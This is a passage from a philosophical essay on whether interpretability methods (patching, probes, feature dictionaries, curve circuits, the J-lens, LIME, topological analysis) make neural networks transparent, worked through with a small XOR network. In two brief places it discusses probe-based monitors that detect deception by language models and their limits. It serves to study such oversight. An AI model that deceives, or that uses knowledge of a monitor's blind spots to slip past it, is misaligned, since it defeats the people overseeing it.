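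Patching results depend on the choice of inputs. If x is (1, 0) and the reference is (0, 0), then h2 is 0 in both runs and replacing it has no effect, even though the network needs h2 to compute XOR. Patching can also put the network into a state it would never reach by itself, such as one where it outputs 2. In a larger network, a zero effect does not show that a component is unused, because another component may carry the same information. In the XOR network, the weight of 0 rules out an effect for every input, but few cases are so simple.

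A researcher can test whether one feature causally affects another by patching the first and measuring the second, further downstream, instead of the output. Path patching narrows the test by replacing only what passes along a single connection. Testing every connection of a large model this way requires a separate run for each. Edge attribution patching is faster because it estimates the effects of all connections from two forward runs and one backward calculation of gradients. It assumes that effects are proportional to the size of the change, which is only approximately true in a nonlinear network.

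Researchers can also combine patching with probes. Once a probe has supplied a direction w, they can remove from an activation vector only the part that lies along it:

h′ = h − ((h·w) / ‖w‖²)·w.

They then continue the run with h′ in place of h. For w = (0, 0, 1), the direction from which a probe decodes a perfectly, this sets h3 to 0 on every input and leaves the outputs in the table unchanged.

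## The view that these methods can reveal a network's structure

Deleting h3 from the XOR network shows that the network can do without it. An explanation of how the network computes XOR also has to cover what h1 and h2 do and how the output combines them. Several philosophers of science think that researchers can explain much larger networks this way if they study the weights and intervene on the network as well as studying its representations. They draw on the new mechanism, an approach to scientific explanation that has done well in biology and neuroscience. Mechanists hold that explaining what a system does means identifying its parts, their activities and their organisation. In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Rabiza (2026) applies the approach to explainable AI (XAI), the field that tries to make AI systems understandable, and replies directly to Creel's doubts about neural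 networks.

### Taking a system apart and rebuilding it

Mechanists and Creel largely agree about what an explanation needs, since her requirement of parts and causal relations comes from accounts of mechanistic explanation. They disagree about whether anyone can meet it for a deep network. Creel worried that the units are too small and numerous for a map of them to help. Mechanists answer that the map need not show individual units, because mechanisms contain other mechanisms. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a nerve cell firing. In an account of the brain this is a single activity, but it has its own mechanism, in which ion channels open and close. Scientists choose the level that suits their question and stop at parts that people in their field consider unproblematic. If a network has larger parts with definite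 roles, a map of those parts might be short enough to understand.

Rabiza describes the search for such parts as three steps, which he takes from the philosopher William Bechtel and his co-authors. Decomposition divides the system's behaviour into simpler functions, or the system itself into components. Researchers start with guesses and revise them as they learn more. Localisation assigns each function to a component and requires evidence that something in the system performs it. An optional third step, recomposition, puts the parts back together in a model.

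For the XOR network, decomposition might split the task into counting the inputs that are 1 and correcting the count when both are. Localisation assigns the counting to h1 and the correction to h2. Recomposition would then mean building a new network from those two units alone, with output weights of 1 and −2, and checking it on all four inputs, where it gives the right answer. Someone who had wrongly assigned the correction to h3 would discover the mistake at this step, because h1 − 2·h3 is −1 for the input (1, 0), where the answer should be 1.

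Rabiza argues that a neural network can have a mechanism, even though it is usually a mathematical specification that a computer simulates by multiplying matrices, and no object in the machine corresponds to h1. He thinks a specification can have parts with functions, just as a Turing machine has a tape and a processing device even if nobody builds one. Strict mechanists might object, because they want an explanation to include every causally relevant part, down to the physical details. Rabiza accepts that such an explanation of a network is only a "mechanism sketch" that leaves out the hardware. This seems good enough for structural transparency, since Creel's definition concerns how code realises an algorithm, and code is abstract in the same way.

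### Coordinated discovery

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that most XAI research follows a divide-and-conquer strategy, in which each method answers a particular question for a particular audience, and the answers never combine into an understanding of the system. Their example is CLIP, an image model trained to match pictures with text from the internet. Sticking a written label such as "phone" on an apple could make CLIP classify the apple as a phone. A method that highlights the important part of the image would pick out the label but wouldn't explain why CLIP relied on it instead of the apple. Researchers who looked inside the network found neurons that respond to both images and text, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict.

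Kästner and Crook therefore want XAI researchers to work more like life scientists. These researchers would look for recurring patterns inside a trained network, propose a function for each, test the proposal with several methods, rule out rival explanations and then repeat the process with better hypotheses. A single XAI method gives only partial information, just as EEG measures electrical potentials but cannot reveal the brain's anatomy.

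This cycle starts with the study of representations. Chris Olah, one of the researchers behind the curve circuits described below, gave the reason in his slides *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*: "The weights can only be understood if we understand the neurons". A weight of 0.3 between two units means little until one knows what the units respond to. Williams and colleagues distinguish two parts of this knowledge. A feature has a vehicle, which is the unit or direction that takes part in the computation, and a content, which is the property the vehicle represents. Researchers can propose both by studying activations.

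Representation-based analysis alone cannot show that a proposed vehicle has a function in the network. Kästner and Crook cite Freiesleben's 2024 evaluation of two popular techniques for interpreting image models, which found neither sufficient to support conclusions about the functional role of a network's parts. On the mechanist view, researchers use representation-based analysis to propose the parts, and interventions and weights to establish how the parts are related. How well this works depends on the case.

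### Curve circuits in InceptionV1

Kästner and Crook rely on *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021), as does Rabiza. The paper studies InceptionV1, an image classifier with 22 layers. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, in which small filters slide across the image and compute the same weighted sum at every position, so each filter responds to the same pattern wherever it appears. Ten neurons in the fifth convolutional layer respond to curves, each most strongly to a different orientation. The team wanted to know how the earlier layers build these detectors.

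They began with the neurons' responses. To study what each neuron in the first five layers detects, they used feature visualisation, which synthesises an image that activates a neuron as strongly as possible. They labelled the neurons and sorted them into families, such as colour contrasts, lines, curves and Gabor filters (detectors for edges at a particular angle). These images can mislead, however. The supposed curve detectors might have learned a finite set of curved objects rather than curves in general. The researchers therefore tested these neurons on natural photographs and artificial curves, and found that the responses did not depend on the curve's colour or on whether it was filled in.

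The researchers then traced the connections backwards from the curve detectors to the input, recording which families of neurons fed into which and with what weights. *Curve Detectors*, a companion article by the same group, mentions this as a reason for choosing curves, because the detectors lie only a few layers deep and one can trace every chain of neurons to the image. In their account, Gabor filters combine into rough lines, which combine into lines and early curves, which combine into curves. At each stage, a detector has positive weights from detectors for shapes that run along its own. The same arrangement recurs for each orientation, so a few sentences can describe a circuit with about 50,000 parameters.

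Finally, the team tried to rebuild the circuit. One member set the weights of an empty network by hand, without looking at the learned weights, to carry out the algorithm the team had inferred. They then tested both networks on the same artificial curves. The hand-made neurons responded much as the learned ones did across a range of radii and orientations.

By the four-part test, the curve study does well within its limits. Studying representations identified the parts, and the weights showed how they are related. Reading relations from weights has an advantage over patching because the weights are the same for every input, so the account describes the whole circuit rather than just one path through it. The account also partly answers Creel's complaint that the modularity of neuron groups is fuzzy. The parts are still neurons, but their features and repeated wiring give a reason to group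 them one way rather than another.

The rebuilt network helps test whether the parts and relations together explain the result. Kästner and Crook call it a severe test, in the philosopher Deborah Mayo's sense that a false hypothesis would very probably not have passed it so well. This may be slightly too generous, because the two perceptron networks described earlier compute XOR by different rules and have identical outputs. A good match on artificial curves therefore cannot prove by itself that InceptionV1 uses the same method. The main evidence for the method is the learned weights. The hand-made network shows that connections of this kind are sufficient to detect curves, but it lacks the original's robustness to colour and texture, so the account leaves out some of what the learned weights do.

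The circuit's 50,000 parameters are also only about 1 per cent of the 5 to 6 million in InceptionV1. Later work has reopened the question of what the circuit's parts are. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, used sparse autoencoders to find curve detectors beyond the known neurons, while *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) treats both the neurons and the autoencoder's features as fragments of a single continuous representation of orientation.

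### Circuits made of dictionary features

Single neurons in language models are often polysemantic, so the procedure that worked for curves has to use units other than neurons there. Rabiza's second example is a 2023 study in which Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on a deliberately small language model. Using 8 billion data points, they decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A human rater, who did not know which were features and which were neurons, found the features much easier to interpret. Features also did better than neurons when one language model wrote a short description of each and a second used the description to predict when it would be active. Turning a feature on changed the model's output in predictable ways, which is evidence that features contribute to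 the output but does not show how one feature affects another.

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) used dictionaries for the layers of two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, to study behaviours such as subject-verb agreement. They estimated how much each feature contributed to the model's preference for the correct verb form, using pairs of sentences that differ in whether the subject is singular or plural. They made similar estimates for the connections between features in different layers and kept the features and connections with the largest effects. The result is a graph whose nodes are dictionary features and whose arrows represent causal contributions.

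Like edge attribution patching, the method estimates effects from gradients. If a feature has the activation z on one sentence and z′ on the other, the estimate for replacing z with z′ is

change in M ≈ (∂M/∂z)·(z′ − z),

where M is the measure of behaviour and the gradient ∂M/∂z is the rate at which M changes with z. The XOR network shows what can go wrong. At the input (1, 1), a small increase in a raises h1 and h2 by the same amount and so lowers the output, with a gradient of −1. The same is true of b. The formula therefore predicts that setting both inputs to 0 will raise the output by 2. In fact the output stays at 0, because h2 stops responding halfway and the gradients change to +1. A technique called integrated gradients corrects the error by averaging the gradient along the path between the two inputs. Here the average is 0, and so is the estimated change. Marks and colleagues used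 both kinds of estimate.

To test a circuit, researchers replaced the activation of each component outside it with that component's average and measured how much of the behaviour survived. Circuits of features could preserve as much of the behaviour as circuits of neurons while being far smaller. This advantage depends on how the neurons are measured, which weakens the apparent support for dictionary features as the right parts. Many comparisons used a layer's output, after the layer had mixed its neurons' activations together. With the activations from before that mixing, and a better way of estimating effects, circuits of neurons can be as sparse and as faithful as circuits of features.

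In a further experiment, Marks and colleagues tested whether the interpretations of the features were useful. They trained a classifier on a model's activations to tell professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the answer as well as profession did. A person then went through the features in the classifier's circuit and switched off those that seemed to concern gender. On new biographies in which gender and profession varied independently, the edited classifier depended much less on gender and identified professions better. This is good evidence that the interpretations were roughly right, since the person chose the features by their apparent meaning and had no examples that separated gender from profession.

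Here the candidate parts came from the dictionary, and interventions, or estimates of their effects, showed that the parts contribute to one another and to the output. The explanation is less complete than the one for curves. A dictionary never reconstructs the activations exactly, so Marks and colleagues had to include the remaining error in their circuits as an extra node that nobody can interpret. Each circuit also covers only one behaviour on one kind of input. Its arrows summarise effects on the chosen sentences, whereas the weights between curve detectors apply to any image.

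### A workspace in language models

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), the most ambitious of the three studies, makes a claim about the organisation of whole models. Its hypothesis comes from neuroscience. According to global workspace theory, the brain consists of many specialised processes that run in parallel, and information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that many of these processes can read from. Gurnee and colleagues investigate whether language models contain something with the same function, and take no position on whether the models have experiences.

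A language model keeps a vector for each token of its input (a word or part of a word), and every layer reads from this vector and writes to it. To find the proposed workspace, Gurnee and colleagues measured how a small change to the vector h in layer ℓ affects the vectors in the final layer. They averaged these effects over a thousand prompts, over positions t in the text, and over the same and all later positions t′:

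J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t).

Multiplying this matrix by the one that turns final vectors into token scores gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. This technique is called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. On average, an activation that lies far along the direction for "rugby" makes the model more likely to produce that word now or later. For the hidden layer of the XOR network, the same calculation would give the output weights (1, −2, 0), correctly assigning zero to h3.

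Unlike a probe or a dictionary, the J-lens selects directions by their average effect on the output. It therefore already uses causal information to identify candidate parts, which changes how the work is divided between the two kinds of analysis.

At any moment only a few of these directions are strongly active. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of weighted sums of a few J-lens directions, typically at most 25, with no negative weights. The J-space part of an activation never accounts for more than 10 per cent of the variance.

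In the central experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. When the model was about to answer "Soccer", for example, they swapped its activation strengths along the directions for "Soccer" and "Rugby", changing nothing else, and it answered "Rugby" instead. Across fourteen categories, the swap put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 88 per cent of trials, even though the researchers had chosen new items from outside its original top ten.

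The researchers tested whether directions outside the J-space worked equally well. They obtained a vector for each concept by taking the model's activations when someone asked about it and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. They then split this vector into its J-space part, which accounted for a median of only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, and the remainder. With changes of equal size, swapping the J-space part succeeded in 59 per cent of trials and swapping the remainder in 5 per cent. Even this smaller effect depended on the J-space, since it disappeared when the researchers held the relevant J-space values fixed in every layer, so that later layers could not write the concept back in. A component can play an important role while explaining little of the variance, as in the XOR network, where the output explained only 7 per cent of the variance in the layer that computes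 it.

However, the result is less surprising than it sounds, because the researchers chose the J-lens directions for their effect on words, and naming a sport means producing a word. Gurnee and colleagues concede that the lens is connected to some extent with what the model says by construction. Experiments in which the model does not simply say the word are more informative. In one, they added the direction for "lightning" to the activations for the user's message. The model did not start talking about lightning, but it reported lightning when describing a thought it had detected. In another, the model had to copy a sentence about a painting while working out 3² − 2. The lens first showed words about arithmetic, then "nine" and then "seven", none of which appeared in the output. The researchers only observed the lens readings in this second experiment, so it doesn't show that the model used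 the intermediate result.

Comparing two tasks on the same passage gives better evidence that the J-space is a distinct part of the model. The model read a passage in the past tense and had to either predict the next word or say when the events took place. "Past" appeared in the lens only when the model had to say when the events took place, although its output fit the tense in both tasks. The model can evidently use information about tense without representing it in the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues also report that when the J-space is suppressed, the model can still produce fluent text and parse its input but struggles with more complex internal reasoning.

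Gurnee and colleagues also claim that the J-space behaves like a workspace only in a middle band of layers, that its capacity is limited, and that its directions interact with the model's weights more broadly than other directions do. The last claim matters most for structural transparency, because it concerns how the rest of the network reads from and writes to the J-space. The comparison with the brain is limited, however. They say that a language model has no obviously separate input processors, and that the broadcasting happens within a single forward pass instead of through recurrent loops.

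In terms of the four-part test, the J-lens identified a part of the network, the J-space, and swapping, clamping and suppressing its contents showed that it contributes to the model's reports and reasoning. The study explains why the model names one sport rather than another once "Soccer" is in the J-space, but not how "Soccer" got there or which computations turn "nine" into "seven". The account covers much more of a network than the curve circuit does, but in far less detail, and over 90 per cent of the variance in the activations lies outside the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens also misses concepts that have no single token. Unlike a block diagram, the J-space is a product of training, so it can help to explain what an untrained network of the same design lacks.

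### What mechanists claim to have shown

Rabiza thinks Creel was right about maps of individual neurons. But he concludes from the curve and autoencoder studies that researchers can now identify better units, so mechanistic analysis can substantially reduce structural opacity even if some operations at the level of neurons remain obscure. He is more cautious about the other two forms of transparency. Mechanistic analysis may not achieve algorithmic transparency, because dividing a model into its functions does not fully reveal the high-level rules that govern the whole system.

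Creel's functional transparency concerns what the whole system carries out. This research programme's best-known success is an algorithm that fits into a sentence or two, but that algorithm belongs only to the curve circuit. Knowing how InceptionV1 detects curves would not let anyone infer how it tells breeds of dog apart.

Mechanistic analysis may also fall short of run transparency, which includes knowledge of the hardware. Rabiza defends treating networks as mechanisms by replying that the explanation describes an abstract specification, but such an explanation leaves out faults that arise when a particular machine runs the model. He says it also leaves out unexpected inputs, which is less convincing because a researcher can patch activations on any input.

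How much structural transparency these methods can provide depends on whether networks divide into parts at all. Rabiza allows that large networks may resemble non-decomposable systems, in which each component's behaviour depends heavily on many others, and that mechanistic analysis may then work only for small subsystems. Kästner and Crook reply that decomposability is a matter of degree. They argue that the approach can be useful even if functions do not map neatly onto neurons or layers, and that researchers who lack concepts for what they find can invent them, as scientists usually do. They consider the curve study good evidence that networks are decomposable enough, but they think the question is empirical and that only serious attempts at mechanistic explanation can settle it.

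## The view that these methods give other kinds of transparency

Someone can accept everything the mechanists found in InceptionV1 and still doubt that studying activations makes a network's structure transparent. On this view, researchers can learn real facts about a network from its representations, such as what it responds to or what it picked up from its training data, but not how its parts work together. Creel took roughly this position on two older techniques, LIME and DeepDream, and her reasons also apply to newer ones.

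### LIME and the rule behind a diagnosis

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is a technique that Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016. Creel considers its use on systems that diagnose patients from their records. Such a system may weigh thousands of tiny factors, and because it gives no reasons, doctors often distrust it. LIME does not look inside the system. It collects the system's predictions for inputs close to one patient's record and fits a linear model to them:

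prediction ≈ c + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ,

where most of the weights are zero. The doctor receives a list of the three or four factors that mattered most, for instance that the system diagnosed flu because the patient had a headache and was sneezing but was not tired.

Creel says LIME's list gives the doctor a type of functional transparency, because it shows the part of the decision rule that bears on this patient. It doesn't give structural transparency, since the diagnostic system never builds a short linear model and nothing on the list is a component of the system. The list is still useful because it can expose strange correlations. For example, it can show that a system treats toe injuries as a symptom of short-sightedness. Creel thinks doctors would get much less from a record of every step the system took.

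The XOR network shows how local these explanations are. Suppose its inputs can take any value between 0 and 1. Near (1, 1), the output is 2 − a − b, so LIME would show that both inputs lower it. Where a + b is less than 1, the output is a + b, so LIME would show that both inputs raise it. Each explanation is correct for its own region, but neither includes a count or a correction.

Even "a type of functional transparency" seems a little generous for LIME, which has access only to inputs and outputs. The two small perceptron networks described earlier follow different rules but give the same output for every input, so LIME would explain them identically. In *How can we trust opaque systems?*, Schuster and Boge (2025) raise the related worry that any method without access to a model's parameters may produce explanations that reflect correlations in the data, or quirks of the method, instead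 of what the model does.

### Dumbbells with arms

Creel's other example is a set of images that Google researchers made in 2015 with DeepDream. They had a network that could recognise dumbbells, among many other things, and wanted to know what it looked for. They started with random noise and altered it step by step, keeping the changes that brought the image closer to what the network classified as a dumbbell. The finished pictures did contain dumbbells, but with forearms and biceps lifting them. The researchers suggested that the network had perhaps never seen a dumbbell without an arm. (They regarded the arms as a mistake. Creel is less sure, since people make dumbbells in order to lift them.)

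In her view, the pictures gave the researchers run transparency, because they revealed a feature of the training data that nobody would have guessed from the network's correct answers. This verdict makes sense if the run is the training run, which had the photographs as its input data, since nobody was trying to understand a particular run on random noise. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) mentions Søgaard's distinction between inference-opacity, which concerns why a network gives a certain output for a certain input, and training-opacity, which concerns why the training data led to the network's parameters. The dumbbell pictures mainly reduce training-opacity.

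Creel also says that the pictures support a high-level understanding of which features the algorithm uses, which sounds more like functional transparency. One picture can evidently provide more than one kind of knowledge, so it is safer to classify the facts that a technique establishes than to assign each technique to a single form of transparency.

The pictures do not provide structural transparency because they don't show which part of the network is responsible for the arms. Researchers can find neurons that respond to an arm, to a dumbbell, and to an arm holding a dumbbell, but each responds to a slightly different aspect of the object, and it is hard to tell which group to change. Creel calls this the "fuzzy modularity" of neuron groups. A programmer can often fix a fault in ordinary software by finding and rewriting the function that causes it. Researchers usually retrain a network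 instead, perhaps after adding photographs of dumbbells without arms, which can fix the fault without anyone locating it.

### Probes, distance tables and dictionaries

Creel does not discuss probes, similarity measures or feature dictionaries, so applying her reasoning to them extends her argument. Both of her verdicts depend on what a researcher learns, and one can also ask what a researcher learns from each of these methods.

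A successful probe does not identify a part of the network, and the network may not use the information the probe detects, as with h3 in the XOR network. A failed probe can be more informative. In the first perceptron network, whose units A and B detect "at least one" and "both", the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce the same activations. No probe on those units can reliably detect whether only the first input is 1, so the output unit cannot be using that property either. In the second network, units C and D detect "only the first" and "only the second", and no probe on them can reliably detect "both", because (0, 0) and (1, 1) produce the same activations. Someone with a few probes could therefore tell which of the two rules each network follows, which LIME could not do.

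This is knowledge about the algorithm, so probes can supply some functional transparency, mostly by ruling algorithms out. They rule out much less in a large network, because another probe might succeed where a linear one fails, and spare units like h3 can make almost any property readable. A deception monitor, by contrast, applies a finished probe to one conversation. Its operator learns about the network's state on that occasion, which is run transparency.

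A table of distances also separates the two perceptron networks. The squared distances between their hidden activations are:

| Pair of inputs | Network with A and B | Network with C and D |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | 2 |
| (0, 0) and (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| every other pair | 1 | 1 |

The table of distances shows which inputs a layer represents similarly, which is another clue to the algorithm. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), which borrows methods from neuroscience, likewise places decoding and the geometry of neural populations at Marr's algorithmic level, to which Creel compares functional transparency. It places causal manipulation at the level of implementation. But the table is only a clue, because different weights on the output unit would give the network a different rule and leave the table unchanged.

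A feature dictionary is harder to assign to one kind of transparency. Much of what people learn from one resembles what they learned from DeepDream. When Bricken and colleagues found features for DNA sequences and Hebrew text, they learned what kinds of text the model had been trained on and could distinguish. The coefficients for a single input describe a single run. But a dictionary also supplies candidate parts, which is the first requirement of structural transparency. Creel criticized LIME partly because it supplies no structural components.

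Those candidates share some of LIME's weakness. A second network calculates the dictionary's coefficients, and the original network never does, just as the diagnostic system never builds LIME's linear model. However, a dictionary's directions belong to activation vectors that later layers receive, so they are closer to the network's workings than a model fitted to its outputs.

Creel says that the decomposition Humphreys wanted gives structural transparency in part, and one could argue that a dictionary does too. But Humphreys also wanted to know how each step leads to the next, which a dictionary doesn't show. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) uses a term that fits better, "mechanistic sketch", from the philosophy of mechanisms. A mechanistic sketch is an incomplete model with gaps where some entities or activities should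 be. If the features are real parts of the network, a dictionary is a sketch that has entities but no activities.

### What a network has learned

Besides Creel's three forms of opacity, there are two dimensions that Florian Boge distinguished in 2022. H-opacity concerns how a deep network learns, that is, how training on data changes the function it computes. W-opacity concerns what the network learns. Schuster and Boge stress that this second question is separate from understanding the model itself. Someone could follow every change to the weights while the dumbbell classifier was training without noticing that it was learning about arms, or discover the arms from the pictures without knowing how training had produced them.

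Stein and Raidl distinguish learning opacity, which concerns the training process, from prediction opacity, which concerns the resulting function. They think that because training produces the function, progress on learning opacity will probably help with prediction opacity too. They may well be right about how research will go, and this is compatible with Boge's point that one can reduce either kind of opacity without reducing the other.

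Probes and dictionaries are mainly attempts to reduce w-opacity. Duede describes the logic of a neural network as formally precise but "largely semantically unintelligible", and these methods address that by assigning meanings to activations. But knowing what a network has learned is not enough to know how it works. The hidden layer of the XOR network encodes, among other things, how many inputs are 1 and whether both are. Someone could know this without knowing that h2 cancels h1 when both inputs are 1, which is a fact about how the parts work together.

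*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) makes a similar distinction. Semantic interpretation studies what a network represents, and algorithmic interpretation studies what it computes with those representations. The paper also explains that without semantic interpretation, researchers could only call the vectors representations and the whole computation the algorithm. So even if representation-based analysis gives another kind of transparency, that is no reason to stop doing it.

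In *Explaining What Machine Learning Learns through Explainable AI* (2026), Gim uses Boge's distinction to argue that explanation methods differ in which kind of opacity they reduce. Gim argues that many of them mainly concern the visibility of the computation and leave the structure of the learned representations largely unresolved. This seems to favour probes and dictionaries, which are about learned representations. But Gim also holds that strong trust based on explanations requires more, namely access to the learned structures that produce the output. A researcher could correctly describe what the idle unit h3 represents without getting any closer to those structures.

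People may be unable to say fully even what a network has learned. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) discusses Humphreys's later idea of representational opacity, which arises because the functions between layers are too complex for people to interpret and because the representations are implicit and spread over many units. In a 2017 paper, Alvarado and Humphreys pointed out that some representations have features that match no familiar linguistic concept, and asked whether people might never be able to know them. A probe cannot find such a feature, because someone must first label examples of it. A dictionary can list it, but an interpreter still has to recognise what its strongest examples have in common. Kästner and Crook reasonably answer that researchers can invent new concepts, but researchers may not always succeed.

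### Whether newer methods answer Creel

Mechanists can reply that Creel's examples are out of date. LIME and the dumbbell pictures date from 2015 and 2016, while the curve circuits, the first large feature dictionaries for language models and the circuits built from dictionary features all came after her paper. Rabiza argues much the same, that researchers have since found better units than neurons. Philosophers who write about opacity have noticed the new methods too. Raleigh and Knoks's *Clarifying the Opacity of Neural Networks* (2025) cites Creel and Boge alongside Bricken and colleagues' dictionary study and several papers on circuits.

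The reply is strong against the argument from fuzzy modularity. The experiment by Marks, Rager and colleagues on professors and nurses closely resembles the dumbbell problem. Gender was correlated with profession in the classifier's training data, much as arms apparently were with dumbbells, and switching off the features that seemed to concern gender reduced the fault without any new examples. Creel had thought it difficult to find the subcomponent to modify in such cases, but Marks, Rager and colleagues managed it, though in a small language model and for one simple task.

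It is less clear that the reply helps methods that only observe activations. Probing and representational similarity analysis are older than Creel's paper. Dictionaries have been used in large language models more recently, but building one still requires only recorded activations.

In the mechanists' best cases, the relations between parts came from sources other than the learned representations. The curve study used the learned weights, the circuits of features used estimated effects, and the J-lens used average gradients. Without the weights, the curve study would have consisted of labelled neurons sorted into families and tests of what they respond to. Many of the labels came from feature visualisation, which is essentially the method the Google researchers used in DeepDream, applied to a single neuron instead of the label "dumbbell". In the experiment on professors and nurses, a dictionary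 alone might have revealed features for gender, but not which of them the classifier relied on.

It is important to have some evidence of what one part of the network does to another. Getting it does not always require intervention, since anyone can read the weights without changing a run.

Using several observational methods together might make up for what each lacks. Kästner and Crook recommend testing a hypothesis with more than one method, and Schuster and Boge turn this idea into two criteria. Explanatory robustness requires different methods to produce consistent explanations. Explanation-method robustness, which they consider a precondition, requires a single method to produce consistent explanations in related applications. They admit that methods may agree and still all be wrong, and that researchers usually have no ground truth to check them against.

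The XOR network has a ground truth, but agreement between methods doesn't help find it. The difference of averages for a gives h1 and h3 equal components, their activations are strongly correlated, and each has a correlation of exactly 0 with the output. These results would be the same every time, and they make the two units look alike, but of the two, the network needs only h1.

A researcher who already knew that the output is a weighted sum of the hidden units could use the four rows of the table to solve for the weights, and would get 1, −2 and 0. But she would know that the output is such a sum from the wiring, not from the activations. Even then, if a fourth unit had the same activations as h2, she could not tell from the equations which of the two units cancels h1.

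## The view that a map of parts is the wrong demand

Some philosophers and AI researchers doubt that a map of a large network's parts would be worth having. Mechanists and their critics both think it would be, though they disagree about whether anyone can make one. The doubters differ in their reasons and in the role they leave for the study of representations.

### Doing without transparency

Paul Humphreys thought that when nobody can remove a computation's opacity, scientists should stop insisting on transparency, improve their models by trial and error, and treat whatever connects a model to its solutions as a black box. Lenhard and Winsberg were similarly pessimistic about some climate models. They thought no method could separate the contributions of those models' sub-models.

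On this view, a probe is worth having if it works. The operator of a probe-based deception monitor can count its misses and false alarms without knowing whether the language model uses the information the probe reads. Representation-based analysis would be a useful tool, and nobody would expect it to reveal the network's structure.

Creel replies that scientists often have no independent way to check a computation. Trial and error works only if they can recognise an error. Without some access to how a result was produced, they may be unable to tell a discovery from an artifact. The deception monitor has the same weakness, because its operator can count misses only when someone knows which statements were deceptive.

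But she doesn't demand full transparency either. She accepts that complex systems will always be partly opaque, and asks which form of transparency a given purpose needs. One of her examples is the risk scores that courts use in bail and sentencing decisions. Some of these scores count a defendant's earlier arrests. If the police arrest members of one racial group more often for the same crimes, the scores inherit that bias, and examining the algorithm or the code would not reveal it. A defendant needs to know where the data came from and how the software uses them, which is run transparency. This is a good answer to Humphreys, but it also means that a map of parts is necessary only for some purposes.

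### Topological explanation

Some explanations ignore individual parts. Rathkopf (2015), in *Network representation and complex systems*, discusses a 1998 model by Watts and Strogatz in which a disease spreads through a network of people. At first, people have links only to their near neighbours. Two neighbours of the same person are usually neighbours of each other, which should slow a disease by keeping it within cliques. The average path between two people is also long. Watts and Strogatz found that redirecting a very small fraction of the links at random makes the average path much shorter but hardly affects the cliques. A disease that escapes its first clique can then spread as easily as if there were no cliques. This explains why epidemics can move quickly through cliquish populations, without requiring us to know who infected whom.

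Rabiza (2026), in *Topological explanations of deep neural networks*, applies the same approach to AI. He also wrote the defence of mechanistic explanation described earlier, and considers the two approaches complementary. He takes his definition from the philosopher Daniel Kostić. That a has the property F topologically explains why b has the property G if and only if:

1. a has F, and F is a topological property, such as a pattern of connections or the number of holes in a shape;
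2. b has G, and G is an empirical property;
3. if a had had a different topological property, F′, then b would have had G′ instead of G;
4. the fact that a has F answers the question why b has G.

The third condition excludes mere correlations. A falling barometer goes along with storms, but changing the reading would not change the weather.

Rabiza's simplest case comes from a 2014 essay by Olah. A network has to separate two classes of numbers. Class A runs from −1/3 to 1/3, and class B runs from −1 to −2/3 and from 2/3 to 1, so A lies between the two halves of B. Suppose the hidden layer has one unit, with an activation function that rises smoothly. The unit can stretch, squeeze or reverse the number line, but it can't change which points lie between which others. Whatever the weights, A stays between the two halves of B, so no single threshold separates the classes. Adding more one-unit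 layers does not help.

Two hidden units are enough to classify the data. If one becomes active above −1/2 and the other above 1/2, a number belongs to A when the first is active and the second is not. Units A and B in the first perceptron network solve XOR in the same way. In Rabiza's analysis, F is having one hidden unit and G is failing to classify the data. The failure follows from mathematics and needs no experiment to confirm it, so the explanation is not causal in the usual sense.

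This explains failure convincingly, but it explains much less about success. A network with two units and the wrong weights also fails, so the third condition holds only if it means that a larger network could have classified the data, not that it would have. The number of units is also the same before and after training, so it cannot explain what training added.

Rabiza claims that topological explanations provide functional transparency. In Olah's case, the topology only rules out some algorithms. The two perceptron networks for XOR follow different rules even though their wiring is identical, with both inputs feeding both hidden units and both hidden units feeding the output.

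Other topological explanations concern what a network has learned. Gabrielsson and Carlsson (2019) studied the filters in the first layer of trained image classifiers and found that they reliably form a loop. The filters detect edges at different angles, and an edge detector rotated far enough returns to its starting position. Networks with a clearer loop tended to do better on new data. To test whether the loop made a difference, they trained three versions of a network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. One version had its first layer fixed to an ideal loop of filters, another had it fixed to random filters, and the third learned its own. On SVHN, another set of digit images, the version with the ideal loop was substantially more accurate than the other two.

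Rabiza calls this one of the literature's clearest cases of evidence from manipulation, though he points out that nobody tested what happens when a network loses a loop it has learned. The result also has a rival explanation, because the ideal loop gave the network good edge detectors, which might have helped whether or not they formed a loop. Rabiza acknowledges the general problem that changing a topological property usually changes other properties too.

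Corneanu and colleagues (2020) used topology to predict how accurate a network would be on new images. They built a graph of the network's neurons from the correlations between their activations, and based their predictions on the holes in the graph's shape. The predictions were off by 4.6 to 8.45 per cent, about as good as estimates from a labelled test set. Analysing representations can therefore be useful without making a network's structure at all transparent. However, Rabiza notes that the evidence is only correlational, and he regards many results of this kind as candidate explanations rather than established ones.

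Such a graph also cannot show which parts contribute. In the XOR network, the activations of the idle unit h3 correlate with those of both h1 and h2, so the graph would connect all three closely.

### Systems that do not divide into parts

Rathkopf argues that network science is most helpful with non-decomposable systems, and Rabiza thinks that large neural networks often behave as such systems. If what each component does depends on its interactions with many others, the number of combinations to study becomes very large. A layer of 512 neurons, the size that Bricken and colleagues decomposed, contains 130,816 pairs of neurons and more than 22 million groups of three. If most of those groups had effects that nobody could predict from their members, a list of parts and relations would be too long to be useful. Researchers could still measure global properties, such as the shape of a layer's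 activations.

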